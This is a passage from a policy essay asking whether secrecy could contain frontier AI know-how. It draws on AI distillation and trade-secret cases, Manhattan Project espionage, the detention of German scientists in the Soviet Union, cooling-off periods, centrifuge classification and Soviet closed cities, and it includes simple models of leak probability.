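Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%, and that it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. Anonymous sources then told The Information, a technology news site, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which supposedly had weaker defences. If this unverified report is true, Anthropic's defences mostly moved the problem to OpenAI, which would matter less under a regime with a single developer.

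### Linwei Ding and the files he took from Google

Only theft can move a large amount of private code and documentation at once. The best-documented case in AI involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Starting in May 2022, he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account for almost a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They would have helped a company build a training cluster but did not explain how to make a frontier model.

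While Ding was still at Google, a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which Zhisuan advertised its experience with Google's computing platform and promised to "replicate and upgrade" it. Prosecutors said that when Ding was in China, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

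At his trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that prosecutors had to prove Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and the judge found too little evidence of that.

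On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient. Both sides have appealed, the Justice Department to reinstate the espionage counts and Ding to contest his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the move egregious and said the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen secrets. One of the five, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

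Legal action came long after the files had left Google. The case is weak evidence of how much a rival gains from such a theft, because Zhisuan developed a software platform for training models but is not known for any frontier model. A theft by a competent intelligence service might help a rival much more and never reach court.

### Researchers who change employers

Hiring is a legal way to get much of the same knowledge. In mid-2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including some who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, and reportedly offered a few people $100 million or more. Meta's previous flagship model, Llama 4, had disappointed many users. Its next flagship, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, a point below GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier.

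Meta already had many chips and a large AI staff, so the recruits were not the only reason for its progress. But it got close to the frontier within about nine months of hiring them, which fits the view that experienced people are very valuable to an employer with enough hardware.

Companies can sue when they think a departing employee took secrets. A court can order the employee to return files, but it can't easily stop an engineer from remembering which experiments failed. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain confidential code and business information. OpenAI denied wanting other laboratories' secrets.

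### What secrecy has and hasn't slowed

The leading laboratories used to publish much more. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and its training data mixture. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, data, training computation and training method, citing competition and safety. Newspapers reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months. The fall in Stanford's transparency scores between 2024 and 2025 suggests that the trend towards secrecy has continued.

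Some companies also keep secrets from their own staff. While developing o1, OpenAI reportedly allowed employees to discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues who had been admitted to it. Such rules limit what each departing employee knows, but they can also slow the work, as they did in the Soviet bioweapons programme.

A six-month publication delay is longer than most of the general lags in the table, so it could protect a method for about as long as a strong competitor needs to catch up, but only if nobody else publishes first. DeepSeek described how it built a reasoning model while OpenAI was still keeping its own method secret, and the K2 Team has since released almost everything it used. A regime would have to stop every capable team from disclosing the method, including teams that discovered it independently.

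Secrecy has been most effective against distillation. OpenAI hid its models' reasoning, which denied outsiders the most useful text to copy, and Anthropic says its safeguards stopped at least 90% of the copying on its platform. Secrecy has been much less effective against rediscovery, where the delay was about four months for o1. In overall capability, others have trailed the leaders by roughly three to eight months, but an unknown part of that gap exists because the leaders have more chips. There is little sign that secrecy has slowed the movement of people between American companies, and too few thefts have become public to estimate its effect on theft.

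All these delays date from a period when the followers could buy or rent thousands of chips and query the leaders' models. Without either of these, they would probably have taken longer.

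## Atomic espionage and how much time it saved

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, guarded its know-how more tightly than any AI company does now. It hid even its existence from the public and Germany. Soviet agents still obtained a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and at least one of their sources escaped notice for 70 years.

### The silence in the journals

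Physicists began censoring themselves before any government made them. In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit organised a voluntary committee that reviewed papers on fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, and could ask the authors to hold them back. In one example from Bernstein's *Secrets*, Glenn Seaborg's group in California discovered plutonium that December and submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war. *Time* reported that the journal had gone from two issues a month to one because so little unrestricted research remained.

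Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, had already published a useful paper on calculating critical mass, the amount of material needed for an explosive chain reaction, after wondering whether he should. According to the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), a conversation with the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, two Soviet physicists used the paper to calculate that a bomb might need only ten kilograms of material.

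The silence of foreign physicists also alerted Soviet physicists to secret nuclear work abroad. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and a colleague in Leningrad discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. They expected foreign physicists to respond, and none did. A Soviet physicist quoted by the bookseller Ptak later recalled that the lack of American reaction helped convince his side that the Americans were building a bomb. In 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that nuclear articles had disappeared from foreign journals. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* reports that he concluded the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* adds that Flerov had already sent the physicist Igor Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb, and that nobody knows whether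 Stalin saw the letter.

Flerov was right, but he probably had little influence. In October 1941, a spy in London had sent Moscow a secret British report that concluded a bomb was feasible, and Soviet leaders had done nothing with it for nearly a year. A ban on publishing AI research could give outsiders a similar hint about which subjects matter, but a weaker one, because the leading AI companies already withhold most of their methods.

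### What Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass knew

The army used compartmentalisation, telling people only what they needed for their own jobs, to limit the damage any one disloyal person could do. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff report from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, estimated that about 200,000 people had worked on the wartime projects in the United States, Britain and Canada. Many didn't know that their work had anything to do with bombs. Only a few hundred had both the training and the access to give the Soviet Union a broad account of the secrets, and Soviet intelligence concentrated on them.

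Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British mission, was the most valuable of these. In New York he worked on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the uranium used in bombs, and he was one of three Britons with access to every part of that research. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, where the committee believed nobody had withheld any weapons information from him. He passed on extensive written data about both gaseous diffusion and weapons. The most useful part may have been the finding that plutonium atoms split spontaneously too often for the simplest kind of bomb to work. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test, so they could not have discovered this themselves at the time.

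Theodore Hall was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos from Harvard. He worked on experiments for implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with explosives. In late 1944 he offered what he knew to Soviet intelligence. Hall had seen much less of the project than Fuchs, but the Soviets now had two physicists who didn't know about each other describing the same weapon.

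David Greenglass was an army machinist who made moulds for the bomb's explosive charges. He learned far more than his job required and gave a courier, Harry Gold, sketches and a written explanation of the whole weapon. But when a Soviet official asked him for a formula for the charges, he couldn't supply it. Gold later offered to visit Greenglass again on a trip to see Fuchs, but his superior said it wasn't worthwhile. The committee ranked Greenglass the least useful of the four people it held responsible, though it thought he might have known practical details that Fuchs did not.

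Compartmentalisation therefore worked reasonably well against Greenglass and badly against Fuchs, whose job was to understand how the parts fitted together. Vetting didn't stop Fuchs either. Britain vouched for him and for Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, two other physicists discussed in the committee's report. The Americans accepted its word without making their own inquiries because Britain was a sovereign ally. A joint international AI project would have the same difficulty if each member state vetted its own researchers.

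### How the Soviet programme used the material

Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet secret police, suspected that the British report of 1941 was a trap because the information was too good. Kurchatov, who was about to take charge of the Soviet research, read it in late 1942 and judged that very good physicists had written it.

Kurchatov couldn't tell his colleagues where such ideas came from. The Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarising Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, explains that he proposed promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and the physicists then investigated them independently. Many assumed that another Soviet group had been working on the same problem, and they credited Kurchatov with remarkable intuition.

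The arrangement slowed the project, because people repeated work that Kurchatov had already read about. But their results could confirm or contradict the stolen ones, so a manager who distrusted both his spies and his scientists could check one against the other. Beria, who knew no physics, certainly wanted such checks. When the first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, he asked how he could be sure that it was running. Minutes after the first bomb test, he drove up to a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 and asked whether this explosion had looked the same.

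Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, copied the American plutonium design for that first bomb because they were under pressure to be quick. In 1948 Fuchs supplied an account of the American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet leadership set up two groups, only one of which received his material. Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group, came up with the layered design that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. The American concept Fuchs had described turned out not to work. Someone who steals an AI company's unfinished research would likewise get its mistakes, and would need enough skill and computing power to find them.

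### Eighteen months, and the case for uranium

The Joint Committee concluded that the four men had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. It reasoned that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least that much further along by 1951. The committee published no calculation, and it included Pontecorvo among the four, who had fled east in 1950 but whom nobody had shown to be a spy.

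Others made different guesses. The newspaper article *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* reported that Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union between one and two years. William Laurence, a *New York Times* journalist who had visited Los Alamos during the war, thought the gain was at least three years and possibly ten. Holloway, who unlike these people had access to Soviet participants, has suggested that without the spies the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, instead of 1949. In the 2018 interview he said only that the Soviet project would have gone more slowly.

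There is a good argument that uranium supply, rather than design information, set the pace of the Soviet programme. Medvedev (2015) notes in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* that the Soviet Union mined no uranium ore until 1942. In August 1945 it was still unclear where the programme would find enough. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, General Groves had secretly secured 97% of the world's known supply for the United States and its allies. By 1951 the Soviet project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of whom were searching for uranium or mining it.

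Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town in 1945. Kurchatov estimated that it saved the Soviet project a year on its first reactor. This one lucky find of raw material may therefore have saved nearly as much time as all the spying.

Kurchatov's original target for the bomb was 1947. That date slipped because of production problems, including a plutonium reactor that engineers had to shut down for a year. Fuchs had described in detail the American method of making highly enriched uranium, but the Soviet Union had none until 1951, so that part of his information contributed nothing to the first bomb. This fits the evidence on tacit knowledge.

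If design and mining proceeded in parallel, the test had to wait for whichever finished last, so faster design would have saved little. But some of the design work depended on properties of plutonium that Soviet physicists could measure only after their reactors had made some. Spies supplied those properties earlier, which let the physicists prepare a design while the plants were still under construction. On balance, a saving of one to two years seems plausible, but Laurence's estimate of ten years seems too high. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports that RAND researchers considered prewar Soviet nuclear physics as advanced as any country's.

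In AI, a rival with few chips would likewise gain less from stolen training methods than one that already had large clusters and lacked only the methods. But the stolen methods might also reduce the number of chips the first rival needed.

### What Western intelligence found and missed

The United States gathered atomic intelligence too. Groves sent the Alsos mission into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how close Germany had come to a bomb. In late 1944, papers that a German physicist had left behind in Strasbourg convinced Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, that there was no German bomb. Holloway cites an estimate that the whole German project involved about 1,000 people. The British later secretly recorded conversations among interned German scientists, which showed that Werner Heisenberg, their best-known physicist, was unclear about how much fissile material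 a bomb would need.

Nobody can say how much Allied secrecy contributed to Germany's failure to build a bomb. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, points out that the failure is weak evidence that German officials knew nothing, since they might have had information and not believed it.

Goudsmit could read German papers because Allied troops had occupied the laboratories. The United States had no such access in the Soviet Union and, according to Gordin, no agents there. In September 1948 the CIA put the earliest likely date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

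People with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts. Groves's knowledge of his uranium monopoly encouraged him to tell the Senate in 1945 that a secret Soviet effort might take 15 to 20 years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz guessed five years in 1946. None of the estimates Gordin examined explicitly allowed for espionage, and none foresaw how much Stalin would take from his population to pay for the bomb. A government running an exclusive AI project could make a similar error if it judged rivals by the chips it knew about and assumed its secrets were safe.

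The spies were also hard to find afterwards. Canadian investigators had a notebook containing Fuchs's name about four years before his arrest, according to Time's *Worse Than Murder*, but for a long time nobody saw its significance. Venona, an American project to decipher Soviet intelligence telegrams, finally exposed him. A summary by the US codebreaking agency, AFSA (1950), dates his identification, from messages sent in 1944, to August 1949, the month of the Soviet test.

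The same summary claimed that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the spy ring, but Hall was free and was never prosecuted. Pruitt explains that many suspects escaped trial because the government kept Venona secret until 1995 and so couldn't use it in court. Two historians identified another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, much later, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). The historians were still waiting for files that might show what he had passed on. An AI regime would probably also learn of its worst leaks years late, and could easily mistake the absence of known leaks for success.

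### The odds that nobody talks

A simple model shows why the number of people matters. Suppose each of $N$ people who hold a secret has a probability $p$ of leaking it in any year, independently of everyone else. The chance that nobody leaks in $t$ years is

$$P(\text{no leak}) = (1-p)^{Nt}$$

Dean said in 1950 that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, which is close to David Luan's estimate for frontier AI. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and $t$ is ten years, the chance of no leak with 150 holders is $0.9999^{1500}$, or about 86%. With 5,000 holders, the estimated technical staff of the top AI companies, it is $0.9999^{50000}$, or under 1%.

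The wartime rate was much higher than 1 in 10,000. The Joint Committee counted three confirmed spies among the few hundred people who knew the most. If "a few hundred" means 300 and they had access for about three years, the rate was roughly 1 in 300 per person per year. At that rate even a group of 150 would have less than a 1% chance of keeping a secret for ten years.

People don't leak independently, however. Greenglass's wife recruited him at the urging of his sister and brother-in-law, and he gave Gold a list of colleagues who might also be willing to spy. Seborer worked with two of his brothers. Many of the spies shared a political cause, and the same government had wrongly vouched for several of them. In AI, a single unpopular decision by the sanctioned project could turn many of its researchers against it at once.

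This changes the arithmetic a good deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something is wrong with the whole project, giving each person a 1 in 1,000 risk of leaking each year, and a 90% chance that nobody would ever leak. The average risk is still 1 in 10,000. But the chance of ten years without a leak is now about 92% with 150 people and 90% with 5,000, so keeping the group small hardly helps. If things go wrong with the larger group, we would expect about 50 people to leak over the ten years. Reality is presumably somewhere between the two models, so it would make sense for a regime to worry about morale and vetting as well as headcount.

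The rate at which people leak also varies. Alan Nunn May seems to have justified his spying by the Soviet Union's status as a wartime ally. The committee knew of no successful atomic spying against the United States between mid-1946 and its report in 1951, although later discoveries are a reason to distrust that record. A researcher's own risk of leaking could rise after a dismissal or a generous foreign offer. Foreign intelligence services would also approach the most useful people first, so those with the most to give away may be more likely than average to leak.

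The model also gives every leak the same value, though Greenglass's sketches were worth far less than Fuchs's data. A leak's value also depends on its date, because old secrets become less valuable as a project improves its methods. Under a halt, the last frontier recipes might still be worth stealing ten years later.

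## How states held, hired and released weapons scientists after 1945

A government can try to contain what scientists know by holding them until the knowledge is out of date, as the Soviet Union did with several hundred German and Austrian specialists after the Second World War. Other governments interned scientists for a few months, hired them permanently or barred them from secret work.

### Six months at Farm Hall

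From July 1945 to January 1946, the Allies held ten German nuclear scientists, including Heisenberg, at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. According to German History in Documents and Images, the Allies wanted information about the German nuclear project, which the Alsos mission had sought earlier.

On 6 August the ten heard on the BBC that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. They had believed they were far ahead of the Allies. *Bomb Apologetics*, in Physics Today, describes how they then came up with a self-serving explanation for their failure, claiming they had wanted to keep the bomb from Hitler. The microphones recorded them working out this story, whereas an ordinary interrogation would probably have produced only the finished version.

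About a week after the broadcast, Heisenberg corrected his estimate of the critical mass to between 20 and 210 kilograms, according to Amusing Planet's *Operation Epsilon* (2022). He could have done the calculation at any time during the war, but he seems to have needed the news that another country's bomb had worked. He found the answer while interned, but internment kept him from telling anyone outside for nearly five months.

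The ten were also out of reach of Soviet recruiters during that time. They complained about the lack of news from their families, but most returned to research in Germany, and there is little sign of lasting resentment. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, in Physics Today, notes that the British kept the transcripts secret until 1992.

Other experts stayed free, including Wilhelm Groth, who had worked on centrifuges for the German wartime project and continued his work at the University of Bonn. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) reports that Brazil secretly sent three chemists to West Germany in 1954 to learn from him, and that US occupation officials blocked a sale of German centrifuges to Brazil.

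### Paperclip and the German specialists in the Soviet Union

Under Operation Paperclip, the United States hired more than 1,600 German and Austrian specialists, many of them experts in rockets and aircraft. It wanted to use their skills and keep the Soviet Union from getting them. The first contracts were short, and soldiers escorted the rocket engineers when they left their base in Texas. Later the government let the specialists bring their families and become citizens. Wernher von Braun's team built army missiles and then the Saturn V moon rocket.

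Officials played down the Nazi records of some of these men to get them into the country, and prominent American scientists objected to the programme at the time. Most of the important recruits stayed permanently, so the United States rarely had to decide when one of them could return home knowing its secrets.

The Soviet Union used both invitations and force to recruit German scientists. In *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000), Pavel Oleynikov, a physicist at a Russian nuclear weapons institute, reconstructs the programme from memoirs and declassified records. He describes how two Soviet physicists posing as secret police colonels asked Nikolaus Riehl, a uranium expert, to join them in Berlin for a few days, but he was away for ten years. Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate, went more willingly because he doubted that he could compete with American physicists. Many others went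 because they wanted to feed their families.

The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) puts the main atomic group at about 400 scientists and technicians, most of whom worked on separating uranium, producing uranium metal or designing reactors. Manfred von Ardenne, one of their leaders, recalled that when Beria told him in August 1945 to build an atomic bomb, he realised that if he did, he would never see Germany again. He proposed that the Germans enrich uranium and leave the bomb to the Russians, and the officials agreed. A researcher who expects to lose the right to leave has a good reason to avoid the most sensitive work, so an AI project with similar rules could lose some of its best candidates.

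The Soviet government rewarded success generously, giving Riehl a first-class Stalin Prize and making him a Hero of Socialist Labour. It also kept the Germans under guard on and off duty, which irritated them, according to the CIA. At Obninsk, south-west of Moscow, many had signed two-year contracts in 1946, but nobody had gone home when the authorities fenced the site in 1948. Two scientists declared a strike, apparently hoping the police would send them back to Germany. The authorities imprisoned both, and one, Karl-Heinrich Riewe, got 25 years in labour camps and essentially disappeared.

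The CIA thought Riehl's group had probably brought forward Soviet production of uranium metal by 6 to 12 months. Oleynikov credits "German resources" with saving the whole programme up to five years, but that includes captured uranium and equipment as well as people. He also assumes that without them the Soviet Union might have needed close to the ten years that American intelligence expected, and American forecasts of the Soviet bomb were poor. The CIA's figure is a better guide to the value of the specialists' know-how, though it covers only one part of their work. Some of that know-how was American, since Riehl's team learned a better way to purify uranium from a Russian translation of the Smyth Report.

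### The cooling-off period

By about 1950 the Soviet Union no longer needed most of the Germans, but they knew too much to be sent straight home. In the autumn of 1952 it gathered most of the scientists at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, where it took them off secret work and let them publish papers for the first time. The first group returned to Germany in March 1955, after a cooling-off period of about two and a half years, and nearly all the others followed by the end of the year. Some technology workers' contracts include notice periods for the same reason.

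For some of them, the real delay was much longer. Riehl's group had finished its basic work on uranium metal by mid-1946, so this knowledge was almost nine years old when the group's members got home.

Britain and the United States ran a programme called Dragon, which the National Security Archive describes as an effort to identify the Germans in the Soviet project and find out when they would return. The CIA used the returning Germans' accounts to compile descriptions of five research sites and a list of the Soviet staff, down to laboratory assistants and guards. Lowenhaupt recounts in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* how traces of the German scientists had already helped the agency piece together the early Soviet programme. Names and places go out of date more slowly than technical methods, so delaying the scientists' return did little to protect that information.

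The returning German scientists could reveal almost nothing about bomb design or plutonium production, because the Soviet Union had never given them access to either. It had also set up Soviet groups to work on the same problems as the Germans, and these groups received the Germans' results but seldom, if ever, shared their own. These restrictions probably protected more information than the wait between the end of the scientists' work and their return home.

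### What Zippe carried in his head

Gernot Zippe's case is the best test of the cooling-off period, because he did know something valuable. The Soviet authorities had found him in a prisoner-of-war camp and sent him to Sukhumi in 1946, where he ran the experiments for a centrifuge group under Max Steenbeck. In March 1948 Steenbeck came back from Moscow with an ultimatum to separate uranium by 1 April or lose the project. Zippe suggested making the centrifuge as simple as possible, and the simplified machine worked on 21 March.

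He continued the work in Leningrad until about 1954 and then spent two years in a transition camp in Kiev. When the Soviet Union released him in 1956, it did not let him take any notes with him, but the design had so few parts that a person could remember it. "I had it in my head," he recalled in The Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, a reprinted newspaper article.

The CIA already knew Zippe's name, because in 1955 another released prisoner, probably a machinist, had given it a diagram of a centrifuge and a list of the people working on it. In early 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission brought Zippe to Washington for a full briefing, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). At a meeting in Amsterdam that year, he was astonished at how far behind Western researchers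 were. From 1958 he rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia, in a project that seems to have been unclassified, as Wellerstein notes. A team of no more than 15 people at Union Carbide then took up the design. Within 15 months they had made their own centrifuges and run a group of them linked together, as a plant would to produce bomb material.

Two years in Kiev had hardly reduced the value of what Zippe knew, because nobody in the West had solved the problem in the meantime. Whether a cooling-off period works depends on how fast the rival is improving. Suppose a departing AI researcher knows methods that need $G$ times less computation than the rival's, and the rival's own methods improve by a factor of $q$ each year. The rival will have caught up with what the researcher knows after

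$$d = \frac{\ln G}{\ln q}$$

years. A ninefold advantage, or two years of progress at the threefold rate, disappears in two years if the rival also improves threefold a year. If the rival is short of chips and improves only 1.5-fold a year, it takes about 5.4 years. If the rival is stuck, as Western centrifuge researchers were, $q$ is 1 and no wait is long enough.

An exclusive regime that kept chips from its rivals would therefore have to hold its former researchers for longer, and a worldwide halt would have to hold them longer still. The formula also leaves out skill, which a researcher can keep up during the wait.

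The United States asked Zippe to join its secret programme and change his citizenship, but he resisted because it reminded him too much of his time in the Soviet Union. By the autumn of 1960 he was working with Degussa, a Frankfurt company that was making centrifuges experimentally, according to Time's *Atoms at Retail*.

Oleynikov reports that Zippe patented the centrifuge design with the consent of the Soviet representative at the International Atomic Energy Agency. A Soviet engineer later accused Zippe of stealing credit for other people's ideas, and claimed that Moscow had kept quiet to hide that it had an even better centrifuge. If a former researcher published one of a sanctioned AI project's methods, the project might face the same choice between objecting and keeping quiet, because an objection would confirm that the method worked.

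### Making the centrifuge secret again

By early 1960 American officials had realised that a country could secretly make bomb material with a centrifuge like Zippe's. One senior official thought 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop the technology. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that anyone could control it but thought secrecy was "worth trying".

West Germany had the most advanced centrifuge programme in the West and the Netherlands was also making progress, so in July 1960 American officials held confidential talks in both countries and in Britain about classifying the work. The West Germans worried that classified nuclear research would look like a weapons programme. They agreed on condition that the talks stayed confidential, and were furious when details leaked to a trade publication. In October the story reached the front page of the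 *New York Times*. Burr notes that press coverage of the effort to classify the technology made the centrifuge's potential better known around the world.

All four governments still went ahead, and the agreement has been in effect ever since. By late 1966 only 495 Americans had ever held a clearance for centrifuge secrets, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons information. This apparent success in limiting American access did not stop A. Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge designs from a Dutch plant in the mid-1970s and whose network later supplied Iran and North Korea.

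Secrecy still slowed the spread of centrifuge technology. In 1964 Union Carbide estimated that an advanced industrial country would need eight years to build a small secret centrifuge plant without help, but only five if it had some technical knowledge of American developments. For a less industrial country such as Brazil or India, the figures were nine years and seven. By that estimate, secrecy delayed each country that didn't already know the methods by two or three years. McCone had most wanted classification to keep the technology from spreading at all, and it failed to do that.

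### Oppenheimer and Qian Xuesen

The United States treated some of its own weapons scientists as risks too. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war. The following spring, a security board spent several weeks questioning him and other witnesses about his former left-wing ties and his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners also voted against it, four to one, a day before his contract as an adviser was due to expire.

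The decision denied Oppenheimer access to new secrets, but he still knew the old ones. He went on running a research institute in Princeton, and there is no good evidence that he disclosed any secrets afterwards. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos protested, and many physicists shunned Edward Teller, who had testified against him. In 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been flawed. An AI project that excluded a respected researcher for opposing its plans could likewise lose the goodwill of people it relied on to keep secrets.

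Exclusion went much worse with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the US military sent him to Germany to question von Braun and other German experts. In 1950 it withdrew his clearance because the FBI suspected he had been a Communist, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, customs officers seized his papers and immigration officers detained him for about two weeks. For the next five years he could not leave Los Angeles County without permission. Immigration officials had ordered his deportation, but the government delayed it, largely so that his knowledge would go out of date.

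Qian spent part of that time writing a textbook on the theory of control systems. In 1955 the United States let him go during negotiations with China over detained Americans. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had wanted to keep him in the country, later called forcing him out the stupidest thing the United States had ever done. In 1956 Qian took charge of China's new missile research academy. China launched its first home-built missile, a copy of a Soviet design, in 1960, and tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966. Soviet advisers and sample missiles had helped until 1960, so we cannot tell how much of this progress was due to Qian. But he was more useful to China as an organiser and teacher than as a source of American secrets, and the five-year delay had not made those abilities obsolete.

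## Closed cities and the scientists who lived in them

A government can put secret work, the scientists who do it and their families in a guarded town from the start, instead of holding the scientists once the work is over. The United States did this at Los Alamos during the Second World War. The Soviet Union built dozens of such closed cities over the next two decades, and many are still closed.

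### Los Alamos behind its fences

Isolation was perhaps the first requirement for the Los Alamos site, according to Truslow's *Manhattan District History* (1973), an official account of the laboratory's non-scientific side. The army chose a ranch school on a mesa in New Mexico, 16 miles from the nearest town, with an entrance that guards could easily control. The name was secret, so residents called the place "the Hill".

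Even in wartime, the most sought-after scientists could bargain over their terms. Groves originally wanted the scientists to serve as officers in uniform. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected, and Groves backed down but kept the right to impose military status later. *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* recounts that the physicist Robert Bacher agreed to come but submitted a resignation that would take effect if the army took over. Isidor Rabi refused to move and worked as a consultant instead.

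One fence surrounded the town and another, 9½ feet high and floodlit, surrounded the technical area. Everyone needed a security clearance and a pass. From December 1943, censors read private letters, which could not reveal where residents lived, what they did or who their neighbours were. Many residents resented the censorship, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Security staff also listened to some long-distance calls.

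Until the autumn of 1944, Los Alamos residents could leave the area only in an emergency. After that they could make trips nearby, but not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque. Los Alamos National Laboratory gives a different travel limit of 100 miles, and says that staff could have no personal contact with relatives and had to report a chance meeting with an outside friend in detail.

Oppenheimer accepted tight controls at the boundary of the technical area so that scientists could talk openly inside it. They could read any document that would help them work better, and they met every week to discuss the whole laboratory's progress. Groves complained about these meetings, and he and Oppenheimer agreed to admit scientists but exclude technicians. Scientists often left documents unlocked, and night patrols confiscated about 30 a week. Open discussion and access to documents helped the work, but also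 helped Fuchs and Hall to spy.

### Arzamas-16 and the plutonium cities

Khariton's team designed the first Soviet bomb at Arzamas-16, about 250 miles from Moscow. The laboratory was first called Arzamas-60, but officials renamed it because they worried that the number would reveal its distance in kilometres from the city of Arzamas. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017) describes how the authorities had cut the town off from the outside world by 1948. They removed closed cities from maps and the residents of Arzamas-16 from the census. Scientists had to write reports by hand because the authorities didn't trust typists, and they had to use code words such as "zero points" for neutrons.

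In *Atomized urbanism*, Siddiqi (2021) argues that the closed cities took their physical isolation and evasive language from the Gulag, the Soviet system of prison camps. Gulag prisoners also did much of the construction. According to sakharov.space, Sakharov described Arzamas-16 as a combination of an ultra-modern research institute and a large camp.

At first, residents of closed cities could leave only for exceptional reasons, such as the death of a close relative or urgent medical treatment. Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia* says they had to prove they needed to leave, give their route and promise secrecy, and they travelled with a cover story. The rules eased in 1954. In 1957 residents began to get long-term passes, which initially let them out once a week. Anyone who came back late could lose the pass for three months.

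In return, the scientists lived well. Sakharov got an enormous salary by Soviet standards and half a comfortable cottage, while people in the surrounding villages were extremely poor. Lev Altshuler, another physicist at Arzamas-16, recalled that leading researchers were highly paid and their families lacked nothing. Residents also avoided military service.

In *Plutopia*, the historian Kate Brown compared two cities that served plutonium plants, Richland in Washington State and Chelyabinsk-65 (now Ozersk) in the Urals. She wanted to know why, for decades, no significant whistleblower had come forward from among the hundreds of thousands of people who had built or run the plants. She concluded that fences and guards were only part of the answer. Plant managers had learned that making workers prosperous was the best way to keep them loyal, and residents could see from neighbouring towns how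 much they stood to lose. At one point, people in Ozersk owned two to twenty times as many cars and appliances as the average Soviet citizen.

Many residents came to value the fence. In polls in 1989 and 1999, residents of Ozersk voted to keep the city closed, and half of the nuclear scientists said they would refuse to stay if it opened. By 1999 residents had good reason to fear life outside, but the 1989 vote came before the Soviet collapse. Security officials had run the city for its whole existence, so it's hard to know how freely people answered.

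### Health, liberty and research

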